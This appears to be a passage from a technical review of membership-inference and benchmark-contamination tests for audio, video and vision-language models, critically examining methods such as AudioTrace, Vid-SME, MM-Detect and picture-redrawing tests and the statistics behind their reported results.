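*Gibberish is All You Need for Membership Inference Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a particular speaker was in the training data of a contrastive language-audio model, which matches recordings with texts as CLIP matches images with captions. The test needs only a written description of the speaker. It searches for a sound that the model matches to the description, does the same for 100 random strings, and classifies the speaker as a member if the results for the description look different from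 those for the strings. On models the researchers had trained themselves, it was right 91% to 93% of the time with LibriSpeech and 82% with Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers. However, random strings are a poor stand-in for non-members, because a description of someone who wasn't in the training data doesn't resemble a random string either.

### When the transcript leaks without the sound

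In speech recognition the transcript is the reference answer, and it can leak through text pretraining alone. LibriSpeech consists of recordings of people reading Project Gutenberg books, and many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia. Tseng and colleagues found the text of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 evaluation utterances in the Pile, along with the text of 10,388 of the 32,796 utterances in Common Voice's English evaluation sets.

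Language models trained on the Pile gave the leaked LibriSpeech sentences slightly higher probabilities than those that had not leaked. Simple word-sequence models trained on neither group did the same, so the leaked sentences were already easier to predict.

To measure the effect of exposure, Tseng and colleagues pretrained pairs of language models with and without 82 books that contain test sentences. In one pair, the books lowered the perplexity of those sentences from 126.3 to 123.8. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, including the books twice lowered it by 4.7, while 82 books from LibriSpeech's training set lowered it by only 0.6. The model had therefore learned something about the particular sentences, not just about old books in general.

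This had little effect on the recognizer's score. The team connected 6.9-billion-parameter language models to a speech encoder and trained only the projector. Most words are easy to predict once the model has the audio, and the largest drop in perplexity on leaked sentences was from 1.858 to 1.834. On those sentences, the contaminated system had a lower word error rate than the uncontaminated one on one test set (3.50% against 3.94%) but a higher rate on another (6.97% against 6.85%).

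### Blind baselines for sound

*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, March 2026) is the most thorough test of naturally trained audio models. It covers Audio Flamingo 3, for speech and general sound, and Music Flamingo, for music, both of which have public training data. Members come from the training splits of eight datasets and non-members from their test splits, with 1,000 to 2,500 of each.

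As in the tests for pictures, the tester works from the probabilities of the model's own reply, calculating 30 measures that include perplexity, Min-K% and Rényi entropy. A logistic regression, trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, combines these measures into one score. Because it learns from the labels, it can use any difference between the splits to tell them apart.

Dong and colleagues therefore trained three blind baselines. The first uses metadata such as length, file size and number of words. The second uses the words themselves, and the third uses properties of the sound such as pitch, loudness and spectrum. The table shows the AUCs.

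| Dataset | Audio Flamingo 3 | Music Flamingo | Blind: metadata | Blind: words | Blind: sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech | 93.8% | 70.9% | 100.0% | 61.1% | 99.8% |
| GigaSpeech | 87.6% | 90.5% | 71.9% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| TED-LIUM | 70.0% | 68.9% | 64.9% | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| VoxPopuli | 62.0% | 68.1% | 55.1% | 60.3% | 66.7% |
| NSynth | 62.3% | 62.1% | 52.7% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
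| CochlScene | 57.3% | 60.4% | 52.3% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| Clotho | 52.4% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| SPGISpeech | 51.9% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 52.0% |

Metadata alone gives 100% on LibriSpeech, so the 93.8% there is not strong evidence of memorization. The test also distinguished Clotho members (captioned sounds) from SPGISpeech members (financial speech) with an AUC of 100%, although the model had trained on both.

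Clotho and SPGISpeech are the only datasets on which all three blind baselines are near 50%, and the membership test is also near chance on both. GigaSpeech is the only dataset on which the test clearly beats every blind baseline. That could reflect memorization, but Dong and colleagues note that GigaSpeech's splits follow different transcription standards, which simple word counts may not fully capture.

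They conclude that the models protect individual examples well, but the data support only the narrower conclusion that these 30 measures find almost nothing when the tester scores the model's own reply. AudioTrace's results show that a tester who has the true training text may do much better.

Dong and colleagues also argue that the models do retain the link between a voice and its words. They replaced the recordings with silence, noise, or computer-generated versions, which for the speech datasets were synthetic speech in one standard voice. On VoxPopuli, the AUC fell from 62% and 68% to between 48% and 54%. On NSynth, a set of musical notes, silence and noise lowered it from 62% to about 50%.

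This is weak evidence for such a link. The paper calls both datasets relatively clean, but its sound baseline reaches 67% and 63% on them. Replacing the sound also removes the acoustic differences between the splits, so the AUC could fall to chance even if the models had memorized nothing. However, the test's scores on VoxPopuli barely correlate with those of the sound baseline (0.07 and 0.08), so the test may rely on something else, either memorization or another difference between the splits. On the two matched datasets, the AUC started so close to 50% that replacing the sound could hardly lower it.

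### AudioTrace

Sun and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched splits by assigning membership at random. They collected 1,285 recordings of up to five minutes from YouTube videos published in 2026 and made 640 of them members. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a transcript, a caption and an average of 7.45 question-answer pairs for each member. The team then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni, SALMONN-2 and Step-Audio-2-mini on this material for three passes. All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and were released or trained before 2026.

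The recording's owner usually doesn't know what text a developer paired with it, so AudioTrace has the target model supply the questions:

1. The tester gives the model the recording and has it write 30 questions about it. The tester adds a request for a transcript and one for a caption.
2. The model answers all 32, and the tester computes the uncertainty of each answer with Min-K% or an entropy score.
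3. The tester averages the two highest uncertainties. A low average points to membership.

If five answers had uncertainties of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8, the file's score would be 1.6, the average of the two highest. The reasoning is similar to that of Min-K%. Any recording has some easy questions, so the hardest ones should be better evidence of whether the model has trained on it.

| Model | AUC | Members caught at 5% false positives |
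| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 55.2% | 5.7% |
| SALMONN-2 | 59.0% | 9.9% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 59.5% | 10.4% |

The results come from combining four scores. They are modest but probably real, since an AUC has a standard error of about 1.6 points with groups of this size. Blind classifiers that used pitch and length, the transcript, or the sound were right only 51% to 53% of the time. A version that needs only the model's replies and measures how much eight answers to the same question agree reached at most 54.4% on Qwen2.5-Omni.

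AudioTrace works better than applying entropy or perplexity directly to the sound, which gave AUCs of 49% to 52%, and somewhat better than asking the same 30 questions about every recording, which gave 52% to 55%. But the conditions were favourable to detection, because each member appeared in about nine training examples, so the model saw it roughly 28 times over three passes, all at the very end of training. On SALMONN-2, five passes raised the AUC to 63%, and a LoRA rank of 512 instead of 128 raised it to 67%.

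Using the true training questions and answers made a far larger difference, giving an AUC of about 82% for both models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN-2. The test also caught 41% to 44% of members at the same false-positive rate. Before the tuning, similar scoring of the available questions and answers had given an AUC of 48% to 50%, so pre-existing differences between members and non-members do not explain the result.

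The 82% figure is more relevant when a developer trained on a benchmark's published items unchanged. If the developer wrote new questions for the same recordings, the tester, like AudioTrace, has to work without the training questions. Partial matches also help. Keeping only the three generated questions closest to the training questions raised the AUC to 62% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 68% on SALMONN-2, but a real tester couldn't select them without knowing the training questions.

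Sun and colleagues also added noise as loud as the recording. AudioTrace fell to 51% and 52%, and the test with the true questions fell to about 58%. The models therefore retained a little about the text alone, but most of the signal depended on the sound. This result is more convincing than the similar experiment on VoxPopuli because the split here was random. Passing the recordings through an audio codec, which changes the waveform but preserves what a listener hears, made almost no difference.

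### Reversing the frames

*Vid-SME* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2025) introduced the first dedicated test for video-language models. It assumes that a model is more confident about the frames of a video it was trained on when they are in their natural order, and loses more confidence when they are reversed. The tester submits both versions, computes the entropy of the model's predictions at each position the video occupies, and subtracts the reversed value from the natural one. The score is the average of the lowest K% of these differences, and a low score suggests that the model was trained on the video.

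The entropy formula changes from video to video. For probabilities pⱼ, the Sharma–Mittal entropy is

S(p) = (1/(1 − r)) [(Σⱼ pⱼ^q)^((1 − r)/(1 − q)) − 1]

which becomes the Rényi entropy of order q as r approaches 1. Vid-SME sets q between 1 for the video with the most motion and 2 for the stillest one, and r between 1 and 1.1 depending on how much the brightness varies. The idea is that fast motion spreads the model's predictions over more tokens, and a smaller q gives unlikely tokens more weight.

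A drawback is that the score then depends on the video as well as the model. Suppose that reversing the frames changes the probabilities at one position from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With steady brightness, the difference is 0.94 − 1.28 = −0.34 for the video with the most motion, but 0.65 − 1.20 = −0.55 for the stillest. The stiller video looks more like a member, although the predictions changed identically. If members and non-members differ in how much motion they contain, that difference can look like memorization.

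Most of the comparisons use different datasets. For 16 frames per video, the table gives the best AUC among six settings of K and the share of members detected at a 5% false-positive rate in that setting.

| Target model | Members / non-members | Average length | AUC | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video-XL, tuned on NExT-QA | NExT-QA training / test split | 46 s / 37 s | 54.8% | 8.4% |
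| Video-XL, tuned on CinePile | CinePile / MLVU | 160 s / 934 s | 84.0% | 42.0% |
| LongVA, tuned on captions | Video-XL's captioned videos / VDC | 24 s / 30 s | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Video-Instruct-100K / Video-XL's captioned videos | 117 s / 25 s | 60.1% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | Same as above | 117 s / 25 s | 75.7% | 20.4% |

The three highest AUCs come from the pairs with the largest differences in length. In the CinePile comparison, the 16 frames are about 10 seconds apart for members and 58 seconds apart for non-members, so reversing them may disrupt the two groups differently even in an untrained model. On LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, one ordinary entropy score had an AUC of 23.3%. It separated the groups better than Vid-SME did, but members looked less familiar than non-members, which also suggests a mismatch between the groups. The paper acknowledges that distribution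 shift is a challenge for evaluation but reports no blind baseline.

The only comparison within one dataset gave an AUC of 54.8%. But the members were nine seconds longer on average, and perplexity scored 46.1%, about as far below chance as 54.8% is above it. In Vid-SME's ablations on this dataset, results fell when either the reversal or the video-specific formula was removed, but any gain was within a few points of chance. Sampling 16 frames instead of 8 raised the AUC by about one point.

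When adapted to audio, reversal alone seems to help little. Sun and colleagues reversed the order of two-second chunks in AudioTrace's recordings and got AUCs of 50% to 52%, where 50% is chance. They also adapted VideoMIA, a later video test in which the model picks which of several clips comes next, and the AUC was again at most 52%. Either method might work better on video, where the order of events is often easier to follow.

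### Later video tests

Song, Cao and colleagues combine the temperature test described earlier with properties of the video. They ask LLaVA-Video-7B to describe the video at temperatures of 0 and 0.8 and measure how much less similar the second description is to the reference text. A classifier receives this drop in similarity, the similarity at temperature 0, the video's length and amount of motion, and two products of these numbers. Its AUC was 67% to 68% on 350 members and 350 non-members.

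The two groups come from different datasets and are matched only in length. The classifier receives the amount of motion directly, so it could partly separate the datasets without using the model's replies. The reference texts may also differ in style, and a model tuned on one style will write descriptions closer to it. The researchers ran no blind baseline and acknowledge that such differences may remain. They averaged over 100 random train-test splits, which reduces chance variation but does not remove differences between the datasets.

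*VidLeaks* (2026), which tests models that generate video from text, shows how large such differences can be. As a blind baseline, it trained a classifier on the raw videos of its member and non-member datasets. The classifier reached AUCs of 68%, 75% and 82% for the three models' data. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 2% to 7% of members, compared with 12% to 50% for the supervised version of the paper's own test, so the mismatch between datasets may not fully explain that test's results. However, video generators learn to reproduce the video itself, so the result is weak evidence about models that only answer in text.

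Tests on unmodified released models also provide indirect evidence. *LongVT* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL questions from two video benchmarks, Video-MME and VideoMMMU, without any frames. The models still scored well, which the paper takes as a sign of severe leakage, but some questions may be answerable from general knowledge or the wording of the options.

### The evidence by medium

| Medium | Data | Blind baselines | AUC on matched data | Models not tuned for the test |
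| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Several matched collections | Yes | Below 60% | Near chance on four public models |
| Audio | Eight public datasets, two of them matched, and AudioTrace's recordings | Yes | 49% to 52% on public data, 55% to 60% for AudioTrace | Near chance on two public models |
| Video | Five pairs of groups, one from a single dataset | None | 55% | Three public models, all with mismatched data |

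The AUCs on matched data leave out results that relied on the true training text, such as the 82% in AudioTrace's experiments. The table also leaves out the detectors by Emelyanov and colleagues, whose high averages for audio and video come from comparing a model before and after tuning.

Audio tests have now been evaluated about as carefully as image tests, though on fewer models. The evidence for video is weak. The high detection rates come from comparing groups of videos that differ in source and usually in length, and the one comparison within a dataset gave results close to chance. Nobody has yet shown, with matched videos and a blind baseline, that a test can tell which videos a video-language model trained on. AudioTrace's design would apply directly to video. Researchers would collect videos newer than the model, split them at random, tune the model on one half, and score both the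 published questions and new ones.

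## Do a contaminated model's answers survive a change to the question or the picture?

Several contamination tests compare a model's accuracy on the original benchmark items with its accuracy on altered copies. A tester might shuffle the answer options or redraw a road sign to show 45 instead of 35. A model that can read the sign should still answer correctly, but one that has only memorized the original answer may not. These tests use only the model's replies. They don't need a separate group of non-members because each item is compared with its own altered copy.

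The comparison works only if the altered copies are about as hard as the originals. Even then, accuracy can fall on the altered copies when the model hasn't memorized the originals, because models are often brittle. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) notes that a language model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another.

### Shuffled options and masked captions

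MM-Detect, by Song and colleagues, has one test for multiple-choice questions and one for captions. In the first, the tester randomly reorders the options so that the right answer moves to a new position, but keeps the question and picture the same. A model that has memorized the original order should do worse.

The caption test has four steps:

1. Google Translate turns the caption into Chinese and back into English, which produces a paraphrase.
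2. A tagging program finds the nouns, adjectives and verbs in both versions.
3. The tester hides one of these words, chosen at random, in each version.
4. The model looks at the picture and fills each gap with one word.

The caption "A man rides a bike through the woods" might be paraphrased as "A man is cycling in the forest". If the model can fill in a missing word in the original but not in the paraphrase, it may have memorized the caption.

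Both tests use the same two measures. Δ is the accuracy after the change minus the accuracy before it. Φ is the share of all items that the model got right before the change and wrong after it. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and shuffling turns 110 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right. Then Δ is −3 points and Φ is 11%.

Song and colleagues tried the tests on the LLaVA models into whose tuning data they had planted benchmark items:

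| Position of the leaked items in the tuning data | Δ on ScienceQA | Δ on NoCaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No leak | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Early | −3.4 | −5.5 |
| Middle | −2.1 | −3.4 |
| Late | −3.3 | −6.1 |

The drops also grew as the researchers leaked 10%, 50% and finally all of the planted items.

Δ understates how far the leak inflated the ScienceQA scores. On average, the leak raised accuracy by 9.0 points with the answer options in their original order and by 5.9 points with them shuffled. About two thirds of the gain survived the shuffle, presumably because the models had learned which answer was right and not just its letter. On NoCaps, the gain fell from 5.2 points to 1.1 under the caption test, so that test removed most of the inflation.

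### How large a drop can be chance

Many answers change when the options move, even if the model has never seen the question. If a share Φ of the answers go from right to wrong and a share Ψ from wrong to right, Δ is Ψ − Φ, and its standard error over n items is

√((Φ + Ψ − Δ²)/n)

When Song and colleagues shuffled the answer options in 1,340 ScienceQA test items, about 22% of the published LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The change in accuracy, Δ, therefore has a standard error of 1.3 points, so chance alone would often produce a Δ anywhere between −2.5 and +2.5 points.

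Song and colleagues used the planted tests to set their cut-offs for multiple-choice questions. They count a Δ between −0.2 and −1.6 as minor leakage, between −1.6 and −2.9 as partial, and below −2.9 as severe. At this sample size, every "minor" result and most "partial" ones could be due to chance. The −2.1 from one of the planted models could also be due to chance if taken by itself, but the three planted results together are more convincing.

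Φ is even harder to interpret because it mostly reflects how unstable a model's answers are. Song and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that individual items leaked, but a model that guessed at random among four options, before and after the shuffle, would have a Φ of 18.8% (0.25 × 0.75). Fuyu-8B, whose accuracy on MMStar was only slightly above guessing, had a Φ of 17.7%.

### Twelve models in 2024

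Song and colleagues then applied MM-Detect to nine open and three proprietary models, all since replaced by newer ones. They concluded that contamination was widespread and worse among the proprietary models. Only one of the 36 multiple-choice results strongly supports this. On 2,000 ScienceQA training items, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 5.3 points, from 70.3% to 65.0%. That drop is nearly five standard errors, and it barely changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. The next clearest drop, 1.2 points for idefics2-8b, is about two standard errors, which chance would produce roughly once in 36 comparisons.

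Claude's drop could still come from a preference for certain option positions. Suppose each question has two options, and a model picks the first whenever it is unsure, which happens on 30% of the questions. If the first option is right in 55% of those cases, swapping the options lowers this to 45%, and the model's score falls by three points even though it memorized nothing. Such preferences are common enough that *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shuffles its options to reduce their effect.

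The survey's results on MMStar suggest that the position of the right answer affects a model's score. Shuffling the answer options raised the scores of nine of the twelve models, and Yi-VL-6B gained 5.2 points, more than three standard errors. Memory of the original order can't explain a gain. The shuffle probably moved more of the right answers into positions the models favored.

A preference for certain answer positions should affect ScienceQA's training and test splits about equally if the right answers are distributed across positions in the same way. Claude lost 5.3 points on the training items and 2.4 on the test items. The gap of 2.9 points has a standard error of about 1.7, so it is too uncertain to show whether the two splits differ. Placing each right answer in every position equally often would remove the effect of position preference.

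The caption results are noisier. About 40% of the answers can change and each dataset has only 1,000 items, so the standard error is about two points. GPT-4o's drop of 3.7 points on COCO could be due to chance. The two largest drops, 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, came on Vintage, a set of captioned artworks that Song and colleagues included because it was recent and should have leaked less. Those models may have seen Vintage, but the drops may also come from the way the test works. It chooses the hidden word separately in each version of the caption, so the word hidden in the paraphrase can be harder to guess.

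MM-Detect also missed InternVL2-8B, whose tuning data included ScienceQA. The model's Δ was −0.3 on the training split and +0.8 on the test split. It answered 94% of the training questions correctly with the options in their original order and nearly as many after the shuffle. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a contaminated model can go undetected if it generalizes well enough to answer the altered questions, or if the options were shuffled during training.

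Later users have sometimes read too much into small samples. Chung and colleagues applied the caption test to 100 items from each of their benchmark's three sources and found gaps of −0.07, −0.03 and +0.06, which they interpret as low risk. If these gaps are fractions, the largest drop is 7 points, which is severe by MM-Detect's own cut-offs for captions. But with 100 items and the reported Φ of 22%, the standard error is about 6 points, which is too large to support either conclusion.

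### Answering without the picture

A more drastic change is to remove the picture. If a question depends on its picture, a model that still answers correctly may have seen the item before. The test is unreliable for questions that can be answered without the picture, and many benchmarks contain such questions.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes two kinds of question that a model can answer without the picture. Some need only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", and others contain their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" For 57% of the questions in ScienceQA, at least six of eight language models answered correctly without the picture.

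The paper therefore introduced MMStar. Its developers collected questions from existing benchmarks, gave them to eight language models without the pictures, and discarded every question that more than two models answered correctly. They then used 16 multimodal models to gauge the difficulty of the rest and chose 1,500 by hand. The filter removes questions that don't need the picture as well as questions the eight models had memorized. A high score without pictures is therefore more suspicious on MMStar than on ScienceQA.

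Recent models can still answer many benchmark questions without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores on average, and they often described images they had not been given.

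A model can score well on questions about pictures without seeing the pictures, even if no test items leaked into its training data. Asadi and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter text-only model, released a year before the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, and fine-tuned it on the benchmark's training questions without the pictures. On held-out questions, it outscored the average radiologist and every leading multimodal model they compared.

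In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on VSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about videos. They tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but about different scenes. Its score without the video rose from 25.9% to 44.7%, almost as much as its score with the video. The model could exploit regularities such as "2" being the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. A fixed layout of answer options can be an even stronger clue. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task with such a layout.

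Learning to answer without the pictures is harder on MMStar than on VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues gave MMStar's questions to a text-only model, which scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Training the model on four fifths of the questions and testing it on the rest raised its score by only 5.4 points, compared with 13.6 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions.

### A text-only score depends on willingness to answer

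To separate leakage from general knowledge, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* tests each multimodal model without pictures and compares its score with that of the language model it was built on. If the multimodal model does better, its additional training may have included the questions. For example, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without pictures, while its language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%.

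Much of this gap may come from refusals and formatting errors rather than leakage. In the same paper, giving the language models two solved examples to reduce these problems raised Mixtral's score to 35.1% and cut the gap from 17.9 to 8.5 points. Two examples also raised the score of another language model, Qwen1.5-72B, from 8.8% to 40.7% on the image benchmark SEED. Multimodal training teaches a model to answer questions in the expected format, so it can raise a text-only score even if the training data includes no test items.

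The wording of the prompt also affects scores. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), the developers of Video-MME reported a text-only accuracy below 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a slightly different prompt gave 41.4%, apparently because the model stopped refusing. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Naming the benchmark raised scores. They attribute this to patterns learned from the training splits and to leaked test items, but the result can't distinguish the two.

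Song and colleagues tried to suppress guessing by instructing models to say "I don't know." On 1,000 MMStar questions, the instruction lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 44.8% to 25.6%, and they attribute the difference to lucky guesses. But the model said "I don't know" only 238 times. Guessing on 238 four-option questions would yield about 60 right answers, which accounts for only 6 points of the 19-point drop. The instruction must have had some effect besides replacing guesses, so the remaining 25.6% is not a reliable measure of what the model memorized.

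Luck also affects attempts to clean a benchmark by removing questions that models can answer without the picture. Asadi and colleagues remove every question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without it, which eliminated 75% of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. If three models guessed independently among four options, this rule would remove 58% of the questions by luck alone (1 − 0.75³). Using the same rule, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models correctly answered 46% of 4,751 image questions without the image.

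A correct answer without the picture shows only that the model could get the answer from the text or by luck. It is stronger evidence of exposure to the benchmark if the answer is an unusual detail that neither the question nor general knowledge suggests, such as the exact number on a particular road sign.

### Redrawing the picture

Park and colleagues change the picture so that a different answer becomes correct. They call this multi-modal semantic perturbation, and it works as follows for the road-sign item:

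1. The tester picks one of the wrong options at random as the new answer, here C (45).
2. GPT-4o receives the picture, the question, the old answer and the new one, and writes a detailed description of a scene in which the new answer is correct.
3. An image generator redraws the picture from this description. A map of the original's edges guides it, so the road and its surroundings keep their layout.
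4. A person discards any picture that doesn't give the question one clear answer.
5. The tester compares the model's accuracy on the original and redrawn pictures. A lower score on the redrawn ones counts as a sign of contamination.

Since the question and options stay the same, a model that repeats the old answer will now be wrong. Current image generators often fail at text and geometry, so the filter removes many items. Captions cost less than $1.50 per 1,000 pictures, and generating each picture takes 15 to 20 seconds. OpenAI's o3 can replace the human filter. It kept 294 of the RealWorldQA items, of which the human filter had kept 253.

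The table shows results for clean models and for models after three passes over the benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Contaminating training | Original pictures | Redrawn pictures | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, MMStar | None | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| | LoRA | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| | Standard | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, MMStar | None | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
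| | LoRA | 91.5% | 67.5% | −24.1 |
| | Standard | 97.2% | 49.1% | −48.1 |
| LLaVA, RealWorldQA | None | 52.1% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| | LoRA | 79.6% | 44.8% | −34.8 |
| | Standard | 70.7% | 51.8% | −18.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, RealWorldQA | None | 70.5% | 71.4% | +0.9 |
| | LoRA | 88.9% | 61.6% | −27.3 |
| | Standard | 85.2% | 46.6% | −38.6 |

Every clean model scored higher on the redrawn pictures, and every contaminated one scored lower. On MMStar, LLaVA lost 8 to 16 points after one to three passes. For Qwen2-VL on MMStar, the paper's main table gives exactly the scores that its appendix lists for a mixture of six benchmarks, so the table's 96.0% and 99.0% probably belong to the mixture. The figures above are the appendix's scores for MMStar alone.

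The method also flagged LLaVA after three LoRA passes over paraphrased RealWorldQA questions. LLaVA's accuracy was 20 points lower on the redrawn pictures than on the originals. For Qwen2-VL, the gap was 6 points in the same test and only 0.9 points, or four of 440 questions, after a single pass.

The changed picture can also be a second real photograph instead of a redrawn one. NaturalBench contains pairs of real photographs that differ in a way that matters for the question. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on one photograph from each pair and tested it on both. The clean model scored about 66% on both halves. After three passes of standard training, the contaminated model scored 98.6% on the photographs it had trained on and 53.1% on the others.

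Results were much weaker when the model had to describe pictures in its own words. In a test with 500 pairs of generated pictures, the clean model scored 4.7 points higher on the altered set, while the contaminated models ranged from 1.2 points higher to 4.4 points lower. The method missed all three models trained the standard way after one pass.

Park and colleagues also count their method as successful on the LLaVA model whose score didn't rise when they mixed RealWorldQA into ordinary training data. Its accuracy was 1.8 points, or eight questions, lower on the redrawn pictures. If a quarter of the answers differ between the two versions, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the drop could easily be chance. The comparison with the clean model, which gained 4.3 points, is more suggestive, but the method is meant to work without a clean model.

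### Rival tests on the same models

Park and colleagues ran several other tests on the same models. These are the results for LLaVA on MMStar, in percentage points, after one, two and three passes:

| Change to the item | Clean | LoRA | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redrawn picture | +31.5 | −8.3, −13.1, −16.2 | −8.5, −11.5, −13.7 |
| Rotated options | −11.7 | −23.4, −5.1, +1.2 | −16.0, −26.1, −28.7 |
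| Easier wrong options | +34.1 | +1.0, +15.0, +14.8 | +21.0, +17.4, +12.1 |
| No picture, compared with the clean model | | +7.3, +10.3, +11.1 | +0.4, +7.5, −10.7 |

CircularEval rotates the answer options through every position and gives credit only if the model answers correctly each time. Even the clean model loses points under this rule, so a tester can't interpret a drop without a clean model for comparison. The LoRA-trained models also became less sensitive to rotation as contamination increased, which again suggests that they had learned the answers and not just the option letters. The gain of 1.2 points is puzzling, because a model can't score higher under the stricter rule if the original order is one of the rotations. The two scores may come from different runs.

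Choice confusion replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. If the options for the road-sign item were "35", "a giraffe" and "in the kitchen", a model that understood the question would find it easier. A contaminated model might instead pick "a giraffe" because it was trained on that as a correct answer. All the contaminated LLaVA models scored higher after this change, so a rule that flags only drops in score would miss them. But their scores rose less than the clean model's, so comparing them with the clean model would have revealed the contamination here.

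When the picture was removed, contamination usually raised the model's score, but after three passes of standard training the score fell to 8.7%, far below guessing. A model that can't give a usable answer without the picture will appear uncontaminated on this test, even if it has memorized the benchmark.

Park and colleagues also tried three tests for word-for-word memory of the text, such as comparing the likelihood of the original order with that of shuffled orders. None reliably separated the clean models from the contaminated ones.

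### Memory or damage?

Heavy fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model worse at other tasks. Because the redrawn pictures are new to the model, this damage would lower its score on them even if it had memorized nothing. Park and colleagues include no control for this, such as a model that had the same amount of training on different questions.

Damage alone can't explain some of the results. After three passes of standard training on RealWorldQA, LLaVA gained 18.6 points on the original pictures and lost only 4.5 on the redrawn ones. Damage doesn't improve a score, so the model must have retained something specific to the original items. Scores on NaturalBench followed the same pattern, rising 33 points on the photographs in the training data and falling 13 on their partners.

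Other results look much more like damage. After one pass of training, none of the three LLaVA models in the table did better than the clean model on the original items, yet the method flagged all three.

| Training data, and benchmark tested | Original pictures, clean and trained | Redrawn pictures, clean and trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrased RealWorldQA with LoRA, tested on RealWorldQA | 52.1%, 52.0% | 56.4%, 40.0% |
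| Six benchmarks with LoRA, tested on RealWorldQA | 52.1%, 45.9% | 56.4%, 41.6% |
| Six benchmarks with standard training, tested on MMStar | 37.8%, 34.7% | 69.3%, 33.0% |

The third model did slightly worse on the original pictures and lost 36 points on the redrawn ones. If it had remembered the old answers, it would have done better on the originals, so the drop seems to have had another cause. The verdict of contamination was still correct, because the model's training data did include the test items, but a developer who tuned LLaVA carelessly on unrelated data might get the same verdict.

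The wrong answers would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that has memorized the item should often choose the old answer, B in the road-sign example, while a damaged model should spread its errors more evenly. But Park and colleagues report only accuracies. Training on only half the benchmark, as in LeakScale, would also help, since general damage should affect both halves equally.

MM-Detect includes something closer to a control, although Song and colleagues present it as another successful detection. The LLaVA model they tuned on items from ScienceQA's training split had a Δ of −0.5 on the test items, compared with 0.0 for the clean model. That difference isn't detectable with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The models tuned on the test items lost 2.1 to 3.4 points. Familiarity with the task alone therefore didn't make the model noticeably more sensitive to option order,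 which makes it more likely that the larger drops came from memory of the items. A matching control for redrawn pictures would be useful.

### How hard the altered copies should be

Clean models also fail the test if the altered copies are harder than the originals. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models scored lowest on questions that the researchers had written directly from the image, but the paper calls that drop "only suggestive" because the new questions could be harder. When the researchers removed the image and kept the wording, accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, so the models had been using the image and not just the text.

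Park and colleagues avoid false alarms by making the copies as easy as the originals or easier. In one example, the redrawn road sign is larger and more legible than the original. But if the copies are too easy, a contaminated model can pass. Suppose a model can answer a share a of the original questions by looking at the picture, and has also memorized the answers to a share m of all the questions, regardless of their difficulty. It still looks at the picture when the picture changes, and the altered copies are easier by e. The difference between its altered and original scores is then

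e − m(1 − a)

Clean LLaVA scores 37.8% on MMStar (a) and 31.5 points higher on the redrawn copies (e), so its score would drop on the copies only if it had memorized more than about 51% of the benchmark (m). A model could therefore memorize half of MMStar and still pass, as long as it could still read new pictures. The contaminated models failed because their scores on the redrawn pictures fell by about 30 points, and damage might explain that fall. On RealWorldQA, where the copies are only slightly easier, memorizing 9% would be enough to cause a drop.

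The formula also shows why contamination is hard to detect in capable models. Suppose the altered copies are as hard as the originals and a model has memorized 30% of the original answers. If it can solve 40% of the questions without memorization, its score falls by 18 points on the copies. If it can solve 90%, its score falls by only 3 points, because it would have answered most of the memorized questions correctly anyway. InternVL2's result on ScienceQA fits this pattern.

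The best models can pass these tests whatever their training data contained, which is a serious weakness when the goal is to find out whether a developer trained on the benchmark. The weakness is tolerable when checking whether a score is inflated, because a model that does equally well on equally hard new pictures has shown the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

### Released models

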